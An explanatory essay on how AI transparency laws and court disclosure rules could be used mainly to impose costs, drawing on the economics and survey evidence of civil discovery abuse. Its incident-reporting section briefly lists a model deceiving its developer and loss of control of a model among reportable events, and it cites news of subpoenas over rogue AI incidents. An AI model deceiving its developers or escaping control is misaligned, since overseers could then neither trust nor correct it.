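# How AI transparency mandates can be weaponized, and how to design them against it

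## What are AI transparency mandates, and what counts as weaponizing one?

An AI transparency mandate is a legal rule or court order that requires someone to disclose information about an AI system or its use. Most are recent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all adopted or amended major ones between 2024 and 2026, and since 2023 some judges have written their own for the lawyers who appear before them. These mandates exist because the company that builds a system usually knows far more about it than the people who rely on it or oversee it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that more disclosure could improve accountability, competition and public trust.

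A disclosure requirement also gives other people leverage over whoever must comply. Complying takes time and money, and a mistake can bring a penalty, so someone with no interest in the information may still gain by invoking the requirement.

### The three kinds of mandate

An AI-use disclosure is a statement that AI helped make a document, a decision or a piece of content. The broadest duty of this kind is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, and deepfakes must be labelled. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, also lists duties for emotion-recognition systems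 and for AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose provider also built the underlying model and for systems inside the largest online platforms. National authorities enforce them for nearly all other systems.

Some courts impose a much smaller transparency mandate on lawyers. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI would draft their filings or that someone would check whatever it drafted. Other judges followed with rules that vary in wording and scope. Opposing parties can read and contest these certificates, which is unusual among AI mandates.

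Model documentation consists of published training-data summaries, safety frameworks and model cards. Model cards describe a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size who offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data before each release. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), the summary must cover the data's sources, how the data relate to the system's purpose, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law as compelled speech. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, and xAI's appeal was still pending in June.

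The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to far fewer companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Large ones must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

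An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of events, which it calls "critical safety incidents". These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its learned parameters) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of the weights that hurts nobody would not by itself require a report.

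California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law, though New York copied many of California's definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires a yearly independent audit of large developers. All three states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

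In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act's 2024 text requires reports within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules will apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, delayed these rules and simplified documentation duties for smaller firms.

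The main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule and start date | Who must disclose | What, to whom and when | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations); more duties above $500 million revenue | Public: report with each model; large developers also publish a framework. State emergency office: incidents in 15 days | Attorney General only; up to $1 million per violation |
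| California AB 2013, 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Public: training-data summary before release | No enforcer named; general consumer law |
| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Public: as SB 53. Office in the Department of Financial Services: incidents in 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Public: as SB 53, plus audit report. State emergency agency and Attorney General: incidents in 72 hours | Attorney General only; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
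| EU AI Act, Article 50, 2 August 2026 | Providers and professional users of chatbots, content generators and deepfakes | Users and audiences: notices, labels and marks. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks | AI Office or national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, August 2025 | Model providers | Public: training-content summary. Authorities and firms building on the model: technical documentation | AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
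| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of systemic-risk models now; of high-risk systems once those rules apply | AI Office: without undue delay. National authorities: within 15 days at most | AI Office; national authorities |
| Court rules on AI in filings, from 2023 | Lawyers and people who represent themselves, in some courts | Court and opponent: usually a certificate or statement | The judge |

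The three state frontier laws have a gap that the table does not show. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the penalty clauses for faulty reports and unreported incidents cover only large ones. A start-up that trained a very large model would have to report a critical incident but would face no fine under those clauses if it didn't.

### What weaponization means

Weaponizing a transparency duty means using it mainly to impose costs or delay on someone, or to gain leverage over them, rather than to learn what the duty was meant to reveal. The definition includes "mainly" because motives can be mixed. A company may want a rival's documents and also welcome the trouble its request causes.

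Suppose a hospital chain weaponizes a transparency mandate in a contract dispute with a small software firm. The chain already knows from the contract that the firm's triage tool runs on a language model. But its lawyers demand every prompt, log and draft of the model card, knowing that the response will occupy the firm's four engineers through a product launch.

A transparency mandate can be burdensome without being weaponized. The founders of a start-up may resent spending three weeks on its training-data summary under AB 2013, but nobody has turned the duty against them. Legislators chose to impose that work on everyone in their position, and whether it is worthwhile is a question about the rule itself.

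In evasion, the discloser is at fault. For example, a developer's engineers might keep an itemized list of datasets while its published summary reads, in full, "public and licensed sources". Burying ten damaging pages in a million harmless ones is also evasion, even though it burdens the reader, because the aim is to conceal.

A sincere but excessive demand is the hardest case to distinguish from weaponization. Suppose a patients' group suspects that a diagnostic tool performs worse for older women and asks the hospital for ten years of outputs, when a sample of 2,000 records would settle the matter. The group wants the answer, but it does not know how the hospital stores its data. To the hospital, this request may look just like the software firm's, and it may cost more to fulfill.

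That resemblance makes motive hard to prove. The wording of a demand seldom reveals its purpose, and the conversations between lawyer and client that would reveal it are normally confidential. US federal procedure already forbids demands for information meant to harass, delay or needlessly raise costs, and a lawyer who signs a demand certifies that it has no such purpose. A judge who suspects otherwise must usually infer the purpose from the demand and its circumstances.

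Even a public record may not show what a law was meant to do. In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data, citing a legislative analysis of the bill. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Judge Bernal rejected the argument because the passage came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute. There is much less of a record to examine when a private company sends a demand.

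Effects are easier to measure than intent. Bills, staff hours and months of delay leave records, and so do satellite disputes, which are about whether someone met a disclosure duty rather than the matter the duty was meant to bring to light. None of these measures identifies weaponization alone, since complying with a good-faith demand also takes time and money. It is more informative to compare the burden of a demand with what anyone did with the answer. A burdensome demand is suspicious if nobody read the response, but this isn't proof, because a sincere but clumsy request can end the same way.

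### Discovery, for someone who has never seen a lawsuit

The richest evidence on such abuse comes from civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, answers and testimony from the other. Discovery takes place after the opening papers and before any trial, and most cases end without one.

Suppose a warehouse worker loses two fingers to a conveyor belt and sues the manufacturer in a US federal court. The company knows whether its engineers had seen the fault before, but the worker does not. Discovery exists to close that gap. It begins with initial disclosure, in which each side must hand over certain information without being asked: the names of likely witnesses, the documents it may use to support its own case, a calculation of any damages it claims and any relevant insurance. The company does not have to volunteer a damaging memo at this stage, because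 the duty covers only material that helps the party disclosing it.

The worker's lawyer has to ask for the memo. The lawyer can request categories of documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath before trial. If the company objects, a judge decides, based on whether the burden of producing the information is proportionate to what is at stake. A party that defies the judge's order risks sanctions, which can include losing the case.

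The company also pays for its own search under the producer-pays rule, the usual US rule that whoever must hand over information bears the cost of finding it. The Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption in 1978, and judges can shift the cost but seldom do. The rule protects the injured worker, who could not afford to search a manufacturer's archives. It also means a lawyer can spend an afternoon drafting a request that takes the other side months to answer. Impositional discovery is a demand made to impose costs on the other side rather than to get information, and those costs can push an opponent to settle.

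### How far the comparison carries

Discovery resembles an AI mandate in several ways. Both legally require someone to reveal what they would often prefer to keep private, and both back that duty with penalties. Model documentation works much like initial disclosure, since the discloser fills in a standard list unprompted. Regulators can also make follow-up demands, as litigants do in discovery. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) recounts how the Federal Trade Commission questioned companies that offer companion chatbots in September 2025, using a power to require detailed business information without alleging any violation. No AI mandate has a record close to discovery's. Federal courts have run discovery in roughly its present form since 1938, and researchers have surveyed lawyers, counted disputes and compared cases before and after rule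 changes.

The largest difference between AI mandates and discovery is the audience. Most AI mandates require disclosure to a regulator or the public, and an opponent has no direct part in them. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue over a faulty report, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Legislators in New York and Illinois expressly ruled out a private right to sue. The required disclosures are also mostly fixed in advance, so nobody can add to them to punish a particular company, whereas a discovery request is aimed at a chosen target. The two are more alike on cost. New York and Illinois go beyond discovery's producer-pays rule by making large developers bear their own reporting costs and also fund the agency that administers the law.

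Evidence about discovery should therefore apply best to court rules on AI in filings, where an opponent is present and can gain from an error, and worst to the risk summaries that large California developers send to the state in confidence.

Opponents can still file reports against developers. Any person or company, including a competitor, can use the EU's complaint tool to report an alleged breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises. California's SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but while officials must review developers' reports, they can choose whether to review the public's. The law excuses a developer's false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not require outsiders to file reports in good faith.

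Mandated records can also surface in ordinary lawsuits. After a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while reporting rules obliged it to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record. The investors were not weaponizing the rules, since they wanted exactly what the record revealed, but a litigant with worse motives could take the same route. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but nothing in SB 53 stops an opponent in a lawsuit from demanding the developer's own copy.

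## How does a duty to disclose become a weapon?

A duty to disclose creates leverage when one person can trigger it and another has to pay for it. John Setear, then a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, and Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, explained how this works in civil discovery in a pair of 1989 articles. The law professor Elliott (2018) retells their argument in *How We Got Here*.

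Setear identified two gains from sending a demand. The first is informational, since the answer may strengthen the lawyer's case or help the lawyer estimate its value. The second, which Setear called impositional, is that the demand costs the other side money, which can be useful in itself. A rational lawyer sends a demand whenever the two gains together exceed the cost of writing it, so a demand can be worth sending even if the lawyer expects to learn nothing from the answer.

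Easterbrook explained that such a demand is profitable because it usually costs far less to write than to answer. Ten years earlier, William Landes and Richard Posner had shown that settlements depend on the legal costs each side avoids as well as on the merits, so a target facing a larger bill will pay more to escape it. Because judges struggle to tell such demands from legitimate ones, Easterbrook thought sanctions were a hollow threat and favored automatically charging the sender for the other side's costs. He thought the problem arose in big cases between wealthy litigants, not in ordinary lawsuits.

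### What a threat is worth

The economists Cooter and Rubinfeld (1994), in *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, set out the bargaining formally. Let V be the sum at stake and p the claimant's chance of winning it, so that the claim is worth pV on average. Let c be what the claimant would spend by carrying on with the case, and d what the defendant would spend. The claimant should refuse any offer below pV − c, which is what she can expect to have left after a trial. The defendant should refuse to pay more than pV + d, the expected total bill for fighting. Any settlement between those limits leaves both better off:

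pV − c ≤ settlement ≤ pV + d

If the two sides split the savings evenly, they settle at pV + (d − c)/2. Each extra dollar the defendant expects to spend adds 50 cents to the settlement. Kobayashi (2014), in *Law's Information Revolution as Procedural Reform*, calls the second term the "in terrorem" effect, the amount by which expected discovery costs move a settlement away from the merits. It is zero when both sides expect to spend the same.

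*A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (Lahav, 2018) gives an example. A $100 claim with a 50% chance of success should settle for $50 if neither side has any costs. If fighting the case to the end would cost the defendant $100, the claim could settle for between $50 and $150. (Lahav leaves out the claimant's own costs, which would lower the bottom of the range.) If the claimant can credibly threaten to raise the defendant's cost to $150, the top of the range rises to $200, although the claim is no stronger.

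The cost of defending a real case can be large relative to the claim. Elliott cites a 2005 study in which Sherwyn, Estreicher and Heise estimated what employers spend defending employment discrimination claims. Defending a charge before the federal agency cost $4,000 to $10,000, and taking a lawsuit as far as a ruling without trial cost at least $75,000. They concluded that settling a case for $4,000 almost always made business sense, whatever its merits.

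Suppose a state let customers sue over faulty AI disclosures. A clinic claims $20,000 from a small developer because the model card overstated how well a system summarizes notes written in Spanish. The clinic has a 10% chance of winning, so its claim is worth $2,000 on average. Legal fees would be $5,000, so the clinic would lose an average of $3,000 by going ahead.

But the clinic's lawyer can also demand the test logs, training records and internal messages behind the model card, and answering would cost the developer $60,000. The settlement range now runs from −$3,000 to $62,000. An even split gives $29,500, which is more than the clinic could win in court.

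A developer that expected the clinic to drop the claim would offer nothing, so the threat has to be credible. Cooter and Rubinfeld say the claimant must either be able to commit to excessive discovery or be a repeat player who values a reputation for toughness. A law firm that brings such claims every month might accept a $3,000 loss on one of them to keep the others profitable.

Timing can make the threat credible even if the clinic has no reputation for following through. Suppose the clinic spends $1,000 of its $5,000 on writing the demands. Once the lawyer has sent them, the clinic can leave them in place at no further cost, while the developer must answer or risk sanctions. The developer would rather settle for $10,000 than spend $60,000 answering the demands, even if it knew the clinic would later drop the case. A claimant may also gain something outside the lawsuit. A competitor, for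 example, might be willing to pay $3,000 to tie up the developer's engineers.

A judge can defuse the threat by applying proportionality. If the judge limited the clinic to the Spanish-language test results, and those cost $3,000 to produce, the top of the range would fall to $5,000 and the even split to $1,000. The threat therefore works best if the judge never reviews the demand, or does so only after the developer has paid for most of the search.

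Easterbrook believed that trial judges exercised little oversight of discovery. Lahav objects that he cited no evidence, and that the Supreme Court still relied on the claim in 2007 when it made lawsuits easier to dismiss at the outset. The formula shows how much a threat could be worth, but we need data on real cases to know how often people make one.

Excessive demands can also arise when no one is trying to force a settlement, and they cost the recipient just as much. Cooter and Rubinfeld show that a claimant who pays only her own costs will keep sending requests as long as each answer is worth more to her than the request costs to write. She will spend $500 on a request for an answer worth $3,000 to her, even if the other side must spend $20,000 to provide it. Elliott adds, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Bone, that lawyers who bill by the hour earn more from a longer search, whether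 or not their clients want one.

### How the answering side can impose costs

The party that must disclose can turn the duty against whoever asked. It can stall, and Cooter and Rubinfeld note that parties sometimes resist requests to discourage more of them. If the law made requesters pay, a responder could also overspend on purpose, for example by hiring a more expensive lawyer or wasting time on the search. Elliott thinks this is a lesser danger than unnecessary requests, because judges assess legal bills all the time and can spot an inflated one more easily.

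Burying the requester in irrelevant documents works under the usual rule that the responder pays to produce them. Kobayashi points out that discovery requires a lawyer to sort documents on an opponent's behalf. A lawyer who sorts badly hands over fewer relevant documents and more irrelevant ones, which saves the responder money while the requester pays more for review and learns less.

*Modern Discovery Practice* (Lamberth, Cooley and colleagues, 1997) records a case of this kind that Judge Royce Lamberth described at a panel that year. Prison guards had sued the District of Columbia for sex discrimination and asked it to list the people who knew about the events. The District missed its deadline and eventually produced a list of 1,000 names. Two paralegals had spent two weeks copying out every name in the documents and testimony, including those of dead people.

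Lamberth, who had watched the whole dispute, found that the District was acting in bad faith and barred it from calling any fact witnesses at trial. The appeals court unanimously reversed him. It accepted that the list might be too broad, but held that the District might still have been trying in good faith to answer a question about "all persons" with knowledge. It also faulted Lamberth for not considering a milder penalty.

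Padding the list would have been weaponization if the District meant to exhaust the guards' lawyers, and evasion if it meant to hide a few important witnesses. The lawyers would have had the same 1,000 names to check either way.

### Other routes to leverage

Four other routes can turn a disclosure duty into leverage, and most do not need a lawsuit over the disclosure itself.

A disclosure can give someone with the legal power to compel answers a reason to demand much more information. In October 2026, after a series of AI safety incidents, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and also covered marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic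 over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

These subpoenas show how far a demand can expand beyond the event that prompted it. They are not evidence of abuse, because officials who investigate a serious incident broadly are doing their job. An incident report would give an investigator a similar starting point. The investigator would gain information, and a competitor would also benefit if its rival's staff had to spend months answering.

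The competitor itself usually has to sue to get such power. For example, X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and others, then asked the court in January 2026 to compel discovery from OpenAI, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026).

Opponents can also search a company's disclosures for contradictions. This works when the company has described the same system to different audiences or at different times, and when someone can sue or prosecute over misleading statements. The investors who sued over Cruise's crash used a real discrepancy, but a less scrupulous litigant could use a harmless one, such as a test score that changed between two versions of a model card, to support a claim that would otherwise fail. Even an honest company is exposed, since its engineers, lawyers and marketing staff rarely describe a product in the same words.

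Compliance costs can hurt small rivals even if no one sends a demand, when the work costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose a training-data summary costs $30,000 to prepare. That is 3% of revenue for a firm earning $1 million a year, and 0.0003% for one earning $10 billion. The larger firm gains even if it never wanted the rule. It weaponizes the rule if it gets the duty enforced against small rivals mainly to drain their resources, for example by filing complaints about trivial errors. California's AB 2013 leaves more room for this than SB 53, which spares smaller companies its most demanding duties.

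Finally, someone can flood a regulator with filings. This works when filing takes little effort, officials have to deal with what they receive, and empty filings carry little penalty. A developer could report dozens of trivial faults to bury a serious one, or a rival could file repeated complaints to draw investigators toward a competitor. Both tactics take up time officials would have spent on real hazards. In California, developers can flood the regulator more easily than rivals can, because officials can ignore reports from the public. The state's narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits both tactics.

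### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, and, separately, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A subpoena can require people outside a lawsuit to hand over documents. OpenAI was then fighting Elon Musk in court over its plan to become a for-profit business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53, which legislators were still debating. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, according to *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025).

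OpenAI used ordinary discovery here, not an AI mandate. The episode is still a good test of how well outsiders can judge motive, because both sides explained themselves in public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter sharply critical of the company, reproduces their statements and the text of Calvin's subpoena.

Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime with a demand for his private messages to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He believes OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Calvin says Musk doesn't fund Encode and had no part in SB 53, and that he himself might have believed OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had asked only about Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, received similar demands in Oklahoma. He suspected OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks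 before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve its restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He found it odd that a safety group whose funding was not fully public had quickly sided with Musk, and he wanted to know whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered comments to harmonize the bill with other standards. He also said that a deputy was a standard choice of process server and that the law firm had called Calvin beforehand. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, said the main goal was "transparency" about who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

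Some facts support OpenAI's explanation. Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit. According to a news report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Encode had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk advises. Five of the nine requests to Calvin concerned ties to Musk, and two of those five also covered the institute, Meta and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI.

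In the other three requests, OpenAI went further, asking for all of Encode's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's own governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". The funding request broadly fits the stated purpose. The SB 53 request is much harder to reconcile with it, because Calvin's conversations with legislators about a state bill would mostly show how Encode lobbied. Kwon replied that "all" is standard language that lawyers then negotiate down, and that the rest of the subpoena made its focus on Musk clear.

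Calvin says that Encode then objected to the request for private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon says that the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges, that Encode's counsel refused some requests, and that discovery closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. A company that badly wanted those answers would normally have pressed for them, but a lawyer might also drop an overbroad request because it wasn't worth a fight.

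No court settled whether OpenAI had harassed nonprofits. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and Meta's involvement, but that ruling only postponed the discovery and did not address the harassment question.

A recipient's complaint about a disclosure request is weak evidence of abuse by itself, because people with something to hide also complain. Lahav warns that a party with a secret has every reason to portray a request as a fishing expedition. In the 1990s, a lawyer for children poisoned by contaminated apple juice learned from an anonymous voicemail that the US Army had inspected the manufacturer's plant and found its sanitation inadequate. The company had not disclosed the Army's letter about the inspection in discovery. Before the voicemail,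 a broad demand for inspection records might have looked like harassment.

The settlement formula cannot explain what OpenAI stood to gain, since the nonprofits had no claim to settle. Any leverage would have come from distracting them or discouraging other groups from criticizing the company. The subpoenas did burden the nonprofits. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that free legal help spared Encode a bill of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that the Midas Project was unable to get insurance. In January 2026, three months after OpenAI completed its restructuring, the subpoenas were still among the things unsettling nonprofit leaders, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

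The subpoena's text alone shows that OpenAI asked for more than its stated purpose required, but establishing that it did so mainly to intimidate would take evidence that Encode could not see.

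## How common is discovery abuse, and which side commits it?

Nobody knows how often litigants abuse discovery, because courts do not track most requests. Researchers have mostly asked lawyers instead, and the answers vary widely depending on which lawyers they asked and whether they asked about a particular case or the system in general.

The most careful survey came from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts. Lee and Willging (2009), in *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, sampled federal civil cases that closed in the last three months of 2008 and emailed lawyers from both sides. They left out case types that rarely involve discovery, such as prisoners' lawsuits, and any case that closed within 60 days. Of the 5,685 lawyers they contacted, 2,690 (47%) replied. Most questions concerned the lawyer's own closed case, so the answers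 mainly reflect what lawyers remembered about one lawsuit rather than their opinions of lawsuits in general.

### What lawyers remembered about one case

Most of the lawsuits were cheap by corporate standards. The table gives lawyers' estimates for cases with at least some discovery, alongside those from *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change* (Willging, Shapard and colleagues, 1997), a study done for the Center twelve years earlier. The stakes are the gap between the best and worst results the client could realistically expect.

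| Lawyers' estimates (costs in 2008 dollars) | Plaintiffs, 1997 | Plaintiffs, 2009 | Defendants, 1997 | Defendants, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole lawsuit, median | $13,400 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the whole lawsuit, 95th percentile | $267,000 | $280,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Discovery as a share of that cost, median | 50% | 20% | 50% | 27% |
| Discovery as a share of the stakes, median | 3% | 1.6% | 3% | 3.3% |
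| Discovery as a share of the stakes, 95th percentile | 32% | 25% | 32% | 30.5% |

Lahav quotes the $15,000 and $20,000 medians as the cost of discovery alone, but they include everything the client or firm spent on the case. Discovery itself usually cost a few cents for every dollar at stake. But in one case in twenty, it cost plaintiffs more than a quarter of the stakes and defendants more than 30%. The defendants' median cost did not change between the surveys, but their 95th percentile rose by 50%. Lee and Willging warn that two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

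Most lawyers thought that discovery in their case had produced about the right amount of information. Of the rest, more complained of too little than too much, by 36% to 7.5% among plaintiffs' lawyers and 22% to 11% among defendants' lawyers. This is some evidence against the view that excessive demands are the main problem, since even defendants' lawyers, whose side usually has to answer those demands, were twice as likely to complain of too little information.

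Lee and Willging also asked whether lawyers agreed that "discovery is abused in almost every case in federal court". Among lawyers who mainly represent plaintiffs, 55% disagreed and 21% agreed. Among those who mainly represent defendants, 61% disagreed and 16% agreed. Among those who represent both sides equally, 50% disagreed and 23% agreed. These answers suggest that abuse is not nearly universal, but it could still be common, since someone who believed that half of all cases involved abuse would also have disagreed.

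In cases where someone requested electronic records, about 18% of lawyers said the records had not been used. Some of those requests may have been made to burden the other side, but unused records don't prove that, so the figure can't serve as an estimate of abuse.

### Why other surveys found more abuse

The American Bar Association (ABA) Section of Litigation (2009) surveyed its own members that summer and got much more negative answers. Of those who responded, 51% thought discovery abuse was common, 66% said the same of electronic discovery abuse, and 82% thought discovery was too expensive. The Federal Judicial Center administered this survey too, so a difference in who ran the surveys cannot explain the gap.

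However, the ABA Section of Litigation asked for opinions about the system, while Lee and Willging asked lawyers to recall a single case. For example, when the ABA section asked what share of litigation costs goes to discovery in cases that never reach trial, the median answer was 70%. Lee and Willging's respondents gave medians of 20% and 27%.

Lee and Willging asked the same lawyers about one sampled case and about their past experience, and the answers differed widely. Only 2.8% of defendants' lawyers said that the sampled case would not have settled but for the cost of discovery. Yet 58% of those who mainly represent defendants agreed that the cost of federal litigation had, at some time, made at least one client settle a case they otherwise would not have. Both answers can be accurate. If 2.8% of cases end this way, a lawyer who handles 30 cases has a 57% chance of seeing at least one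 such settlement, and half of the lawyers had practiced for 20 years or more. Most lawyers could therefore have seen a forced settlement even if such settlements were rare.

The largest figures come from business groups. The *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), by Lawyers for Civil Justice, Civil Justice Reform Group and U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, asked the 200 largest US companies by revenue about their litigation. It asked about discovery costs only in "major" cases, those that had cost more than $250,000. Almost 20% of the companies answered at least part of the survey, and only some could supply costs for individual cases. Those that could reported average discovery costs of roughly $620,000 to $3 million per case in 2006–2008. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, the companies handed over an average of 4,980,441 pages, of which 4,772 became exhibits.

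Those numbers come from unusually expensive cases. The cutoff was $250,000, and only one defendant in twenty in the Center's sample had costs above $300,000. The page counts are also weaker evidence of waste than they seem, because most documents that matter never become exhibits. In Lee and Willging's sample, lawyers most often used electronic records to prepare or question witnesses before trial, and next most often to help reach a settlement.

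Who chose to answer also matters. About one in ten of the lawyers whom the ABA Section of Litigation emailed replied, and half of those represented mainly defendants. The Fortune 200 companies had an interest in the outcome, since the groups surveying them were asking judges to make each party pay for the discovery it requests. Lee and Willging had a much better response rate, 47%, but they did not adjust for the lawyers who didn't answer because they knew too little about how those lawyers differed from the ones who did.

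### When the answering side hides the evidence

Plaintiffs' lawyers mostly complain about the opposite abuse. In the Center's survey, 64% of them agreed that parties answering discovery requests drive up costs through delay and avoidance. So did 33% of lawyers who mainly represent defendants, even though their own clients are usually the ones answering. The defense lawyers' agreement deserves more weight because it reflects badly on their own side.

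In one of Lahav's examples of what can be at stake, the lawyer for children poisoned by apple juice learned of the Army's letter, and further discovery turned up emails from September 1996 at the manufacturer, Odwalla. They showed that the company had considered testing its finished juice for pathogens after the Army's warning, but had decided against it because the results might bring bad publicity. That November, one child died and at least 25 went to the hospital.

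In another case, a family sued Goodyear, claiming that its tire tended to come apart at highway speed, and asked for the company's test results. Goodyear did not hand them over and, according to the trial court, misled the court about whether they existed. The family settled, and their lawyer later learned of the tests from a news report about a different trial. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that the family could recover only the legal fees that the misconduct had caused. Lahav thinks this is too little to deter a company that could lose far more by revealing a damaging test.

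Her third example, the defective ignition switches in General Motors' Chevrolet Cobalt, involves a defect the company itself did not understand. Families of people killed in crashes sued because the cars had shut off while moving, which disabled the airbags. GM had identified the switch as the cause, but it was an expert working for one of the plaintiffs who figured out why it failed. The plaintiffs could not have known in advance that inspecting the switch would reveal this, so a strict judge might have refused them access to it.

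These cases show that concealment can be deadly, but not how often it happens. The closest figure comes from Wayne Brazil's 1980 study, which Lahav cites. Brazil found that 95% of the lawyers had worked on at least one case that settled without the other side's lawyer learning "arguably significant" information. Like the 58% figure for forced settlements, this is a share of lawyers rather than cases, and it includes lawyers who saw it happen only once in a long career. The study also predates decades of changes to the discovery rules.

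Some discovery costs don't come from one side abusing the other. After the 2009 survey, researchers interviewed 35 lawyers for the Federal Judicial Center's *In Their Words* (2010). Lahav quotes one defense lawyer who said that firms overstaff cases, for example by sending two or more lawyers to question one witness. A plaintiffs' lawyer repeated a saying about defense firms: "You have to feed the tiger first". Defense lawyers usually bill by the hour, so a company's own lawyers may cause some of its discovery costs. A survey of company costs would not separate these from the costs that opponents impose.

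### Is the cost crisis a myth?

Lahav concludes from this record that it is hard to see discovery as a significant problem in the federal courts. She thinks plaintiffs are not very successful at raising defendants' costs enough to affect settlements. She accepts that discovery is very expensive in the largest cases, but argues that the sums in dispute are usually large too. Apple and Samsung together reportedly spent about $1 billion on their patent fight, roughly what Apple then earned from two weeks of iPhone sales. She concedes that surveys of lawyers are weak evidence and that nobody knows how often parties make demands purely to impose costs.

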